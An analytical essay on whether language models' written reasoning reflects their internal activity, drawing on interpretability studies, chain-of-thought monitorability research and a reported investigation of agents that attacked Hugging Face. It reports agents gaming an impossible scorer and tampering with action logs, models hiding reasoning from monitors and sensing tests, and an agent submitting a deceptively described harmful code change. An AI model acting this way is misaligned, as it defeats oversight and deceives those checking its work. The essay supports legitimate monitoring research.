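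### Harder problems without visible reasoning

The necessity argument depends on how much a model can do without writing, and that amount grew sharply in 2026. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

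AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition mathematics student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems of about six minutes at most. These times estimate difficulty and don't translate directly into a number of steps. Still, many tasks that once required a model to write out its reasoning no longer do.

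OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined what makes models harder to monitor through their chain-of-thought. It found that models with better basic training, as measured by lower *perplexity* (how badly a model predicts text), could do more reasoning without writing. Some changes to the architecture had the same effect. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning contains. It calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. The blogger draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence on perplexity and urged all the leading companies to publish the relationship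 for their own models.

The architectural changes might include *looping*, where a model passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a word. A model with 48 layers that loops four times has an effective depth of 192. Outsiders have speculated that GPT-6 Astra works this way. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested how extra loops affect a small model from ByteDance. They gave it questions that included the answer as a user's guess and told it not to mention the guess. When they increased the loops from four to eight, its monitorability score fell from 77.9 to 41.8 per cent on logic questions and from 40.8 to 23.6 per cent on science questions. But the score stayed roughly the same on five of their eight tasks, and looped models were not consistently harder to monitor than ordinary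 models of similar size or depth. Looping alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole change.

The experts AISI interviewed for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in their internal states will replace those that reason in text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to measure and report how monitorable their models are.

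A model that can solve a problem without writing when an experimenter forbids writing may still write when allowed to. Models still write a great deal, and AISI considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning. According to 凤凰网, recent models are better than earlier ones at keeping a topic out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

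Some models now also write as though someone might be reading. During a test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain-of-thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote markedly less reasoning once they were told that a monitor was watching. OpenAI's finding is better evidence of recipient design than a hint test can give, because the agents' reasoning changed when their expected reader did. But it only shows a change in how much they wrote, and researchers would have to compare the wording to see whether the agents also explained themselves differently.

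## Checking stated reasons against the model's internal activity

A psychologist who wonders whether the student really thought of his mother before he said "Tide" has little evidence beyond what he says. But someone with a copy of a language model can save every number the model computes to produce a word, change some of those numbers, and run the model again on exactly the same text. If anything inside a model counts as mental content, researchers can examine it without relying on the model's descriptions.

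Researchers can read a piece of information from a model's activations by training a *probe*, a small classifier, to detect it. In the triangle problem, a probe might detect the 13 before the model has squared anything. That would show that the number was available, but not that the model used it. To test whether the model used it, researchers need an *intervention*, such as overwriting the 13 inside the model with a 15 and checking whether the perimeter changes from 30 to 32.

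Šekrst and Geld describe an intervention of this kind at Anthropic. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the original feature had not represented Texas, the swap would probably have had some other effect or none. The researchers could test this without asking the model how it had reached its answer.

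### How Claude added 36 and 59

When Anthropic's researchers traced how the same model added 36 and 59, they found two parallel paths. In the first, which estimated the sum, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 fed into a feature for sums near 92. In the second, which worked out only the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed into a feature for sums ending in 5. Together these results give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

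The last-digit feature was also active where few people would think of adding, such as in a reference list where the model had to supply the year that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead, as expected if the feature adds last digits.

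When the researchers asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the one. They also traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features, so the model had not switched to the schoolbook method. Part of its explanation is close to the truth, because it did look up the sum of 6 and 9. But it got the tens digit from the estimate, without carrying.

The researchers think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and to add through a separate process. If so, its explanation is much like those that Nisbett and Wilson collected, because the model drew on a common idea about how people add, just as the student drew on common ideas about why people buy a detergent. Anyone who had been to primary school could have given the same explanation without knowing anything about the model. The explanation is also a good account in the sociologists'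 sense, since it would satisfy most people who asked.

Sometimes the internal activity supports a stated reason. The researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked the model to name one other symptom to ask about. The model answered "visual disturbances" and then explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The question had not mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a problem with the bile ducts.

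So preeclampsia was both the stated reason for the answer and a real cause of it. But a doctor who read the case would have given the same reason, so the match doesn't show that the model has special knowledge of itself. Nisbett and Bellows's readers were likewise right about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but outsiders who had never seen the file were right about it too.

### Answers that a probe can read early

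In the addition case, the model explained its answer afterwards. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined chain-of-thought itself in *Reasoning Theater*. They investigated how early researchers can find a model's final answer in its internal activity, and how much later the text reveals it.

They tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps. At many points in each chain-of-thought, they compared three measures:

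- A probe used the activations up to that point to predict which letter the model would finally choose.
- In forced answering, the researchers cut the text off at that point and made the model choose a letter at once.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text so far and judged which letter the model was heading for. It could reply "N/A", and its instructions told it not to solve the question itself.

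On recall questions given to DeepSeek-R1, a probe that used the activity from one token at a time was right only 32 per cent of the time, not far above chance. A probe that combined the activity from all the tokens so far was right 88 per cent. The second probe might be working out part of the answer itself, which is a reason to also look at forced answering, where the model supplies the answer letter.

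On recall questions, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, while the monitor needed much more of the text. On the harder questions, all three started with low accuracy and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarised this by comparing how fast the measures improved as the text went on. In the table, 0 means they improved at the same rate.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
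|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, hard | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very sharp for DeepSeek-R1 and milder for GPT-OSS-120B. Boppana and colleagues trained the probes on recall questions and reused them on the hard questions, where the probes worked less well. But forced answering, which doesn't use a probe, shows the same pattern.

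On a recall question about what people meant by "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90 per cent confidence before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On a question about the programming language Python, however, the probe at first predicted the answer that is right for Python 2. At the 38th step the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, where the rule differs, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point.

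Smaller models seem to depend more on their written reasoning. On the same recall questions, the probe's accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A small model may need several written steps to answer a question that a large model can answer from memory.

#### Theatre without an audience

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out. The word suggests an audience, but they did not vary who would read the text, so they have no evidence that the model was writing for anyone. A person who is sure of an answer may still go through the other options as a check. The monitor was also instructed to treat a discussion of the options as neutral and to reply "N/A" if in doubt, which would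 delay its answer even if the model wrote fairly openly.

Boppana and colleagues' explanation doesn't assume that the model is writing for an audience. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that speakers normally cooperate by being truthful, relevant and clear, and by saying as much as the listener needs. Training for correct answers tends to reward a model for staying relevant and accurate, but not for telling a reader promptly that it has settled on an answer. Boppana and colleagues conclude that monitors interpret models as cooperative speakers even though they aren't.

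Researchers can also use the probe to shorten the reasoning, stopping it once the probe is confident enough and taking the probe's prediction as the answer. Boppana and colleagues report that this cuts tokens by up to 80 per cent on recall questions and 30 per cent on hard ones, with similar accuracy. Their detailed results for DeepSeek-R1 differ because the reduction depends on the confidence required. Stopping at 95 per cent confidence cut tokens by 68 per cent on recall questions, and stopping at 80 per cent confidence cut them by half on hard questions. In both cases the model kept 97 per cent of its original accuracy. Much of the text on recall questions was therefore not a working step towards the answer, though it may have had another function.

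### "Wait" and other changes of mind

The same study gives good reason to doubt that phrases like "Wait" and "Let me reconsider" are also theatre. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step that contained a self-correction, a sudden realisation or doubt about earlier reasoning. They then separated out the chains-of-thought in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90 per cent or more throughout. For DeepSeek-R1 on recall questions, 215 out of 522 chains met this criterion.

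In DeepSeek-R1, the phrases were less than half as common in the confident group as in the rest, at 2.0 per 100 steps compared with 4.5. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 5.3 and 9.6. If the phrases were only a habit of style, they should be about equally common in both groups. If the chains-of-thought in both DeepSeek-R1 groups were equally long, about three quarters of the changes of mind came from those in which the probe was less confident.

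Boppana and colleagues overstate their finding when they write in their summary that such phrases appear "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in the probe, because the confident group still had nearly half as many per step. They also checked whether a change of mind in the text tended to come within ten steps of a jump in the probe's prediction. On recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after a jump as at other times, but there was no such link on hard questions. GPT-OSS-120B showed a different pattern, and the results varied a good deal with the size of the jump and the number of steps.

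"Wait" is therefore some evidence that the model was unsure about the question, but poor evidence of when it changed its answer. A model might write it when two answers are close in probability, and also routinely before checking a sum.

Jeong and colleagues provide further evidence that the words correspond to something inside the model. They found patterns of activity for each type of reasoning step and compared ways of telling the types apart. For the model Qwen3-8B, a classifier that used only the words scored 0.85, and one that used internal activity scored 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same word also produced different activity in different types of step. Vocabulary alone therefore doesn't explain the differences in activity between types of step.

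### Translating activations into English

A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. If a model internally represents its user as probably Russian, probes won't reveal this unless researchers think to look for it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, developed at Anthropic, that generates a written description of an activation without researchers having to specify what to look for.

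The tool has two parts, each made from a copy of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives a single activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The *reconstructor* estimates the original activation from this description alone. The researchers train the two together, without giving the verbalizer correct descriptions to match. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, while the reconstructor learns to bring its output closer to the original.

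The researchers measure success as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) ÷ (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average of all the activations. The double bars with a 2 stand for squared distance. As a simplified example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 1), the reconstruction is (2, 1) and the average activation is (1, 1). The reconstruction is off by a squared distance of 1 and the average by 4, so the FVE for this one activation is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. A tool that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The versions of the tool for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

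Nothing in the formula requires readable English, and in some early runs the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score went up. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting from the style of those summaries. They had asked Claude to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point, and they admit that the request "deliberately leads the witness".

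The resulting descriptions have helped explain some puzzling behaviour. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and told it to use a tool they had rigged to return 492. Claude answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, so a user would naturally have assumed the number came from the tool. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer. A separate tracing of the model's features supported this, because features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while it was reading the problem.

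In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written in English. Descriptions of its internal activity referred to a Russian speaker long before any Russian appeared in the reply. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English and left the answer in the original language.

The descriptions also include a lot that is made up. Some refer to sentences that aren't in the text, or name a source the text doesn't cite. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes, and trust a claim more if it recurs across neighbouring words.

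### Identifying a state without explaining it

Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural language autoencoders*, was less cautious. One section is headed "Understanding what Claude thinks but doesn't say". Šekrst and Geld worry that readers will take descriptions of activations as testimony. They argue that successfully reconstructing an activation from a description shows only that the description contains enough information to pick out the activation, not that it is right about what the activation does.

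They give the example of a description with two parts. The first says that a state becomes active at words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second says that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would barely change the score. A description could therefore score well even if it is wrong about what the model is doing.

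Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tested something similar by deleting single claims from the descriptions. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which seems to support the method. But deleting false claims also did more harm when they were related to the text than when they were unrelated. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how closely a claim relates to the subject, and that deleting true claims does more harm because they are usually the most closely related. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the test doesn't show whether a false claim about the model's reasoning would lower the reconstruction score.

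*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 project from the research programme MATS, supports the objection with an experiment. The researchers built the same kind of tool for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, but used deliberately false statements written by Claude for the first stage of training. For example, Claude wrote that a text about Latin American textiles traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages. After full training, the tool explained 68 per cent of the variance, compared with 70 per cent for a version trained first on honest summaries. But Claude Opus 4.8 rated the tool's claims about the text only 0.7 per cent true. The version trained first on honest summaries scored 7.6 per cent, down from 21 per cent before reinforcement learning.

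Even in the false descriptions, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that the part of a description about the last word matters most for reconstruction. In another experiment, the researchers added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and reinforcement learning soon removed it. So the training removes words that carry no information about the activation, but it can keep false statements that carry some.

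Claude Opus 4.6 is a larger model, and its descriptions were more accurate. About 64 per cent of their claims about themes and 24 per cent of their claims about details were right. Its reconstruction score was lower, however, at 0.61. Reconstruction scores are hard to compare across models, but these give no reason to treat a high score as a sign of accuracy.

The verbalizer is in one respect a better example of recipient design than most chain-of-thought, because training rewards it for words that a particular recipient, the reconstructor, can use. People also read the descriptions, but training reflected their needs only through the style of the summaries and the penalty that preserved that style.

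### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to change what the model did, which is better evidence than the reconstruction score. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model usually finished with a line about a starving rabbit. The description of the model's activity at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit.

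The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between the two to the model's activations at the line break. When the added change was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and typically ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

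The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Adding the difference might also have made "mouse" more likely in general, without changing any plan for the rhyme.

A second experiment is less open to that explanation. Claude's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty, then applied the resulting change in activity at a single point in the instructions. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change in activity, although the edit hadn't added the word "odd" or any odd number. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear in the public version of the model.

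Šekrst and Geld accept both results but deny that the results validate the reconstruction score. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" leads the reconstructor to a different activation, which shows that the word identifies a state. The model's next line, not the score, showed what that state does. They point out that the edit in the second experiment might have altered a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or just a tendency to give even numbers. The model would respond to the edit in the same way in all three cases.

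This reply is right about the score, but it also suggests a use for the descriptions. Researchers can edit a single claim about what a state does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support that claim, and Šekrst and Geld would mark it as unverified. If it changes, researchers can apply the difference between the two reconstructions to the model and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

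Such checks are hardest where Anthropic most wants to use the tool. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one run, it declined to blackmail him. Its stated reasoning contained no suspicion that the situation was a test, but the descriptions of its internal activity did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such signs in more than 5 per cent of the transcripts in ten of 16 sets of tests. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced the suspicion. The signs became rarer when the researchers pushed the model's activity away from test awareness, and tended to become rarer when they made the tests more realistic.

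Something in the model therefore distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that it might be a response to artificial wording or to the layout of exam questions, which would also differ between tests and ordinary use. To call it a belief that someone is testing the model, researchers would need an intervention that changes the belief, the wording or the layout without changing the other two.

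### Labels are descriptions too

In each of these studies, a person or another model chose the words used to describe the internal activity. Anthropic's researchers called the features that add last digits a "lookup table". In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other models and described numbers as lying along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They proposed that the models add by rotating these helices, which they called the "Clock" algorithm.

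The two accounts could be much more alike than they sound, though the models may add differently. A helix climbs as it turns, so its height could give a number's rough size and its angle the last digit. Which account a researcher prefers might depend on whether they are interested in how models store facts, which could favor the lookup table, or in geometry, which could favor the helix.

Other labels depend on a judge. Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the reasoning steps into categories from the mathematician George Pólya's 1945 book on problem solving. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of the human judges on 64 of 84 passages. The probe then learned to reproduce GPT-5's labels, so it identifies as "recall" whatever GPT-5 labels as recall. Similarly, Boppana and colleagues call the probe's prediction the model's "belief", though "a tendency to choose B" might be a more cautious description.

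Edwards's three senses of "script" have counterparts in the sum: the model's correct answers (the pattern), the features that produce them (the structure), and the label "lookup table" (the description). A psychologist has to infer the structure partly from the restaurant employee's words, but researchers can locate and alter a model's structure without asking the model anything. The premise that they reach it *only* through descriptions is therefore false. They still have to describe what they find, though, and as with people, more than one description is possible.

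Interventions can rule out some labels. The label for the last-digit feature implied that swapping it would turn 1995 into 1998, and a different year would have counted against the label. But sometimes two labels predict the same results. One researcher may say that Claude was planning to rhyme with "rabbit", and another that its activity at the line break made "rabbit" more likely seven words later, but both would expect the edit to produce a mouse.

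## How to read a stated reason: one case worked through

In an invented case, a user asks a model for a train's average speed over a round trip, out at 60 km/h and back along the same track at 40 km/h. The options are 48 km/h (A), 50 (B), 52 (C) and 55 (D), and the user adds, "I think it's B." The model writes that the two legs are equally long, so the average lies halfway between the speeds. It adds 60 and 40 to get 100, halves that to get 50, and answers B. It doesn't mention the user's suggestion.

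The right answer is A. If the towns are 120 km apart, the train takes two hours to get there and three to come back, so it covers 240 km in five hours, or 48 km/h. Many people average the two speeds instead, so the model could have made this mistake without any influence from the user.

### What each reading predicts

The derivation can be read as a report of how the model got 50, as an account that makes B acceptable to a user who already favours it, or as a working step that supplies the 100 that the model halves. The table shows what should happen under each reading if researchers change only one thing. Its predictions for the report reading apply if the text is accurate and complete.

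| Change | Report | Account | Working step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the suggestion | Still B, because the text doesn't give the suggestion as a cause | The text no longer has to support B, so the reasons may change | Still B whenever the model writes the same lines |
| Keep the suggestion but change who is asking | The same reasons, perhaps in other words | Different reasons or a different emphasis | A new answer only if the numbers change |
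| Change the written 100 to 110 | No firm prediction, since a true description may have no effect | No firm prediction, though the model may find another way back to B | The model gets 55 and answers D |
| Probe the internal activity | Signs of averaging, and no settled answer before it | No prediction | No settled answer until the model writes the sum |

Suppose researchers run each version 100 times, and the model answers B 80 times with the suggestion and 30 times without it. The suggestion is then responsible for at least 50 of the 80, and the derivation is an incomplete report because it leaves the suggestion out. Suppose also that changing 100 to 110 leads to D in 85 runs, which would show that the model usually works from the written number. The simplest explanation for both results is that the suggestion made the model more likely to average the speeds, and the averaging produced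 the answer of 50. Zaman and Srivastava found much the same combination in real models.

These results don't show that the model was writing for the user. Researchers could test that by having the same suggestion come from a pupil doing homework in one version and a teacher checking an answer key in another. They should compare only runs that end in B, because the model may work more carefully for the teacher and get 48, which would need a different derivation anyway. They could also have the user suggest C. If the model then finds a way to derive 52, its reasons are changing to fit the suggestion.

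### A procedure in four steps

Readers can ask the same questions about other stated reasons. The procedure below combines two fields that have had little to do with each other. Combining them is an inference from their work, not an established method.

1. Ask what the text does and for whom. This step comes from discursive psychology. In the train case, the user has already committed to B, so the model would have to explain an answer of A but can agree with very little explanation.
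2. Compare versions written for different readers. Conversation analysts supply the question, through their work on recipient design. The controlled comparison comes from experimental psychology and machine learning.
3. Test whether the answer depends on the text, by cutting, altering or resampling it. This step comes from machine learning.
4. Claim a cause only with evidence beyond the text. Discursive psychologists supply the warning, and machine learning supplies most of the evidence.

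Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, proposes a standard that helps with the last step. The standard is meant for studies in which language models explain people's decisions, but its requirements also apply here. Researchers should say exactly what they are explaining, choose a test that suits it, and limit their conclusion to the tasks they tested. They should also rule out weaker rivals, such as a system that receives the decision and then makes up a reason for it.

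In the train case, researchers could easily build such a rival by giving a second model the question and the answer B and asking it for a derivation. If readers find the result just as convincing as the original, the original's persuasiveness is no evidence of where the 50 came from. Nisbett and Wilson applied the same test to people by comparing subjects' own reports with outsiders' guesses.

### Who receives the email

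Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, used a similar method to study a more complicated decision. They asked Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, to improve an email seeking money from investors. A legal review in the company's files revealed that its main client was a government agency in Myanmar that used the product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model added a warning to the email in 65 per cent of runs, but never did so when the researchers replaced the surveillance with something mundane.

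They first read the model's reasoning for possible motives and found ethics, the law, the investors' interests and the company's reputation, often several at once. They then removed the material behind each motive in turn. Removing the ethical content cut the rate to 35 per cent, even though ethics was not the motive that appeared most often in the reasoning. This was about three times the effect of any other single change. Removing the material about the company's reputation made almost no difference. The rate fell to about 3 per cent only when they removed several kinds of material together.

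Aditya and Gerson also changed the email's recipient. The model included a warning 88 per cent of the time when writing to the company's board, 29 per cent to a reporter, 23 per cent to a regulator and 11 per cent to landlords. They conclude that the recipient's financial stake in the company matters. Confidentiality might explain the figures just as well, since an employee could properly discuss an internal legal review with the board but not with a reporter or a landlord. Aditya and Gerson acknowledge that it is often hard to know what such a change has altered. Either way, the model adjusted what it disclosed to suit the recipient, but the experiment doesn't show whether it adjusted its reasoning too.

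### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises studying what the agents had done and why. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

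Many of the exercises were impossible as set. Agents given one of these looked for a way to cheat. They believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions to check that they had solved the exercise as intended, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains-of-thought, more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. That was far too much text for three people to read, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. To study motives, they had it label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, with several labels allowed per agent. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 as seeking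 shared infrastructure or login credentials, and 21 as trying to help other agents. It also picked a main motive for each agent, which was understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or records for roughly 30 per cent.

METR writes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and not by stealing answers. The Decoder's earlier article *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* instead says that the agents broke in to steal solutions. METR's wording is suitably cautious, as it is in the table of motives, where METR refers to "detected apparent reasoning" and warns that nobody had checked the labels in detail. A less careful heading elsewhere states flatly that agents "were motivated" to help one another, though it covers everything they did on the message board and not just the attack.

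#### The reasoning as a report

The agents' actions fit the reasons they wrote down. Before the attack, most of the activity on the message board already went into finding ways to fool the scorer. Many agents were also very confident that their exercises were impossible, so a stolen solution would have been little use to them. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped to find a link between Hugging Face and the programs used in the exercises, and seemed to lose interest in the attack when others found none. (Its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of time.)

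This is good evidence of what the agents were trying to get, but weaker evidence of what caused them to join. OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, so the investigators couldn't rerun it with one thing changed. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. This could strongly affect an agent without the agent ever mentioning it. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (Browning and Theunissen, 2026) draws on social scientists' methods for understanding unfamiliar cultures, and argues that some of a model's odd behaviour is better explained without attributing reasons to the model. A habit left over from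 training would be a good candidate for that kind of explanation.

#### The reasoning as an account

It is unusually clear whom the agents were writing for. The agents expected the scorer to read their actions, and at least 20 per cent of them showed interest in tampering with the record of those actions. But they seemed not to expect it to read their reasoning, and one wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR searched all the transcripts for agents planning to manipulate their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. It isn't sure why, but suggests that the agents may have learned not to worry about this because OpenAI avoids training on chain-of-thought. The agents therefore had less reason to present their reasoning favourably than their actions, which makes the reasoning better evidence, though training may still have shaped its wording without any plan on their part.

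The messages between agents are much closer to ordinary conversation. One agent had promised to run an experiment that would help the others but might make it fail its own exercise, and then tried to put it off. Another agent argued that it had nothing left to lose and asked it to "please honor commit". In its reasoning, the reluctant agent weighed the chance it would be giving up against "continuity and fairness" and decided to go ahead, though the investigators could not confirm that it did. These agents held one another to their promises for a few days, whereas Muhammad found no practice that held Claude to what it had written.

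Some of the reasoning also reads like an excuse. One agent noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then wrote "task impossible, peers doing it" and continued. A person might say the same thing after being caught. But the agent wrote it before continuing, so writing it may have made the agent more likely to continue.

The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's accounts of the agents' transcripts. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound *too* serious, because the other agents had approved the change. METR warns that its picture of the agents may therefore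 be too charitable.

#### The reasoning as a working step

The attack took days and many decisions that depended on earlier ones. A model couldn't work through that many without writing, so the transcripts very probably contain plans that the agents used. But an agent may not have needed to write down its reason for joining.

Researchers could test the stated motive in a sealed simulation. They would take transcripts up to the point where an agent was about to join, tell some of the agents that nobody would check how they had solved the exercise, and see whether fewer joined. Researchers could do this even without the main model, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5 per cent of the agents, is publicly available, although the two models might behave differently.

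### Two uses that need no claim about internals

A reader can check an argument without knowing where it came from. Anyone who tries the train problem with a distance of 120 km will find the derivation is wrong, whether the model averaged the speeds because of sycophancy or a lack of ability.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) recommends using models' explanations this way. He calls them "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process that produced the answer, but thinks they can still help people justify, question and evaluate the answer. Someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula, for example, mostly needs to know what the formula does, not how the model came up with it. If the user asks the model to explain itself, Sarkar would have it say that it can't, then give arguments for and against its answer.

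Sarkar's claim that such explanations *cannot* reflect how the model reached its answer is too strong, because a transformer can draw on much of its earlier internal activity when it explains itself. The advice holds without that claim, but the reader needs some independent way to check. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers whose court filing cited cases invented by ChatGPT. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which told them that the cases were real and in the legal databases.

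Sociologists can also study reasoning text as a record of common explanations. *From Bias to Social Epistemology*, a 2026 conference paper, does this with the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their attitudes since 1972. The researchers had GPT and Gemini models answer the survey's questions as people of different backgrounds and write out their reasoning. They then mapped which causes appeared in the text, in what order and for which groups, "without claiming access to model internals".

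They found that the reasoning often combined characteristics in a way that was more than additive, which sociologists call *intersectional*. For example, the reasoning written for a Black woman might include explanations that appear neither for Black men nor for white women. Mills would have recognised the project as a study of vocabularies of motive, the reasons that seem fitting for different people. Such a study is possible even if the written reasons had no effect on the survey answers.

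The text is still only indirect evidence about people. A model asked to answer as someone in 1972 may rely on what later writers said about the period, so researchers would need to compare its explanations with ones people gave at the time. Playing a role may also change a model's output less than it seems to. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) tested models on labelling hate speech, and even with the best-performing roles, they scored within about two percentage points of their results with no role. Those scores measure the labels and the words the models picked out as evidence, but the explanations might differ more.

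### Can any text be given a social function?

Roediger and Wheeler complained that the discursive model of memory excluded nothing, and the first step of the procedure is open to the same complaint. An analyst can interpret answer B as deference to the user and answer A as a display of independence. If the model mentions the user's suggestion, the analyst can say it is giving the user credit, and if it doesn't, that it is hiding its deference. Since the analyst can interpret any answer this way, the interpretation doesn't explain why the model gave the answer it did.

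Analysts of conversation can partly defend their readings by looking at what happens next. Jimmy's reply is evidence that he heard "rock solid" as blame. A derivation in a log has no reply, so the evidence has to come from the second step. Researchers should name the reader and say what they expect to change before they look at the results. For instance, they might predict that the model will check its answer more often for a teacher than for a pupil.

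The researchers also need to know how much the wording varies when the reader stays the same. If they collect 100 derivations for the teacher and 100 for the pupil, some differences will appear by chance, and they will find more of them if they count more features. Comparing a second batch of 100 for the teacher with the first would show how large these chance differences usually are. If the gap between teacher and pupil is no larger, the researchers have no evidence that the model was writing for either of them.

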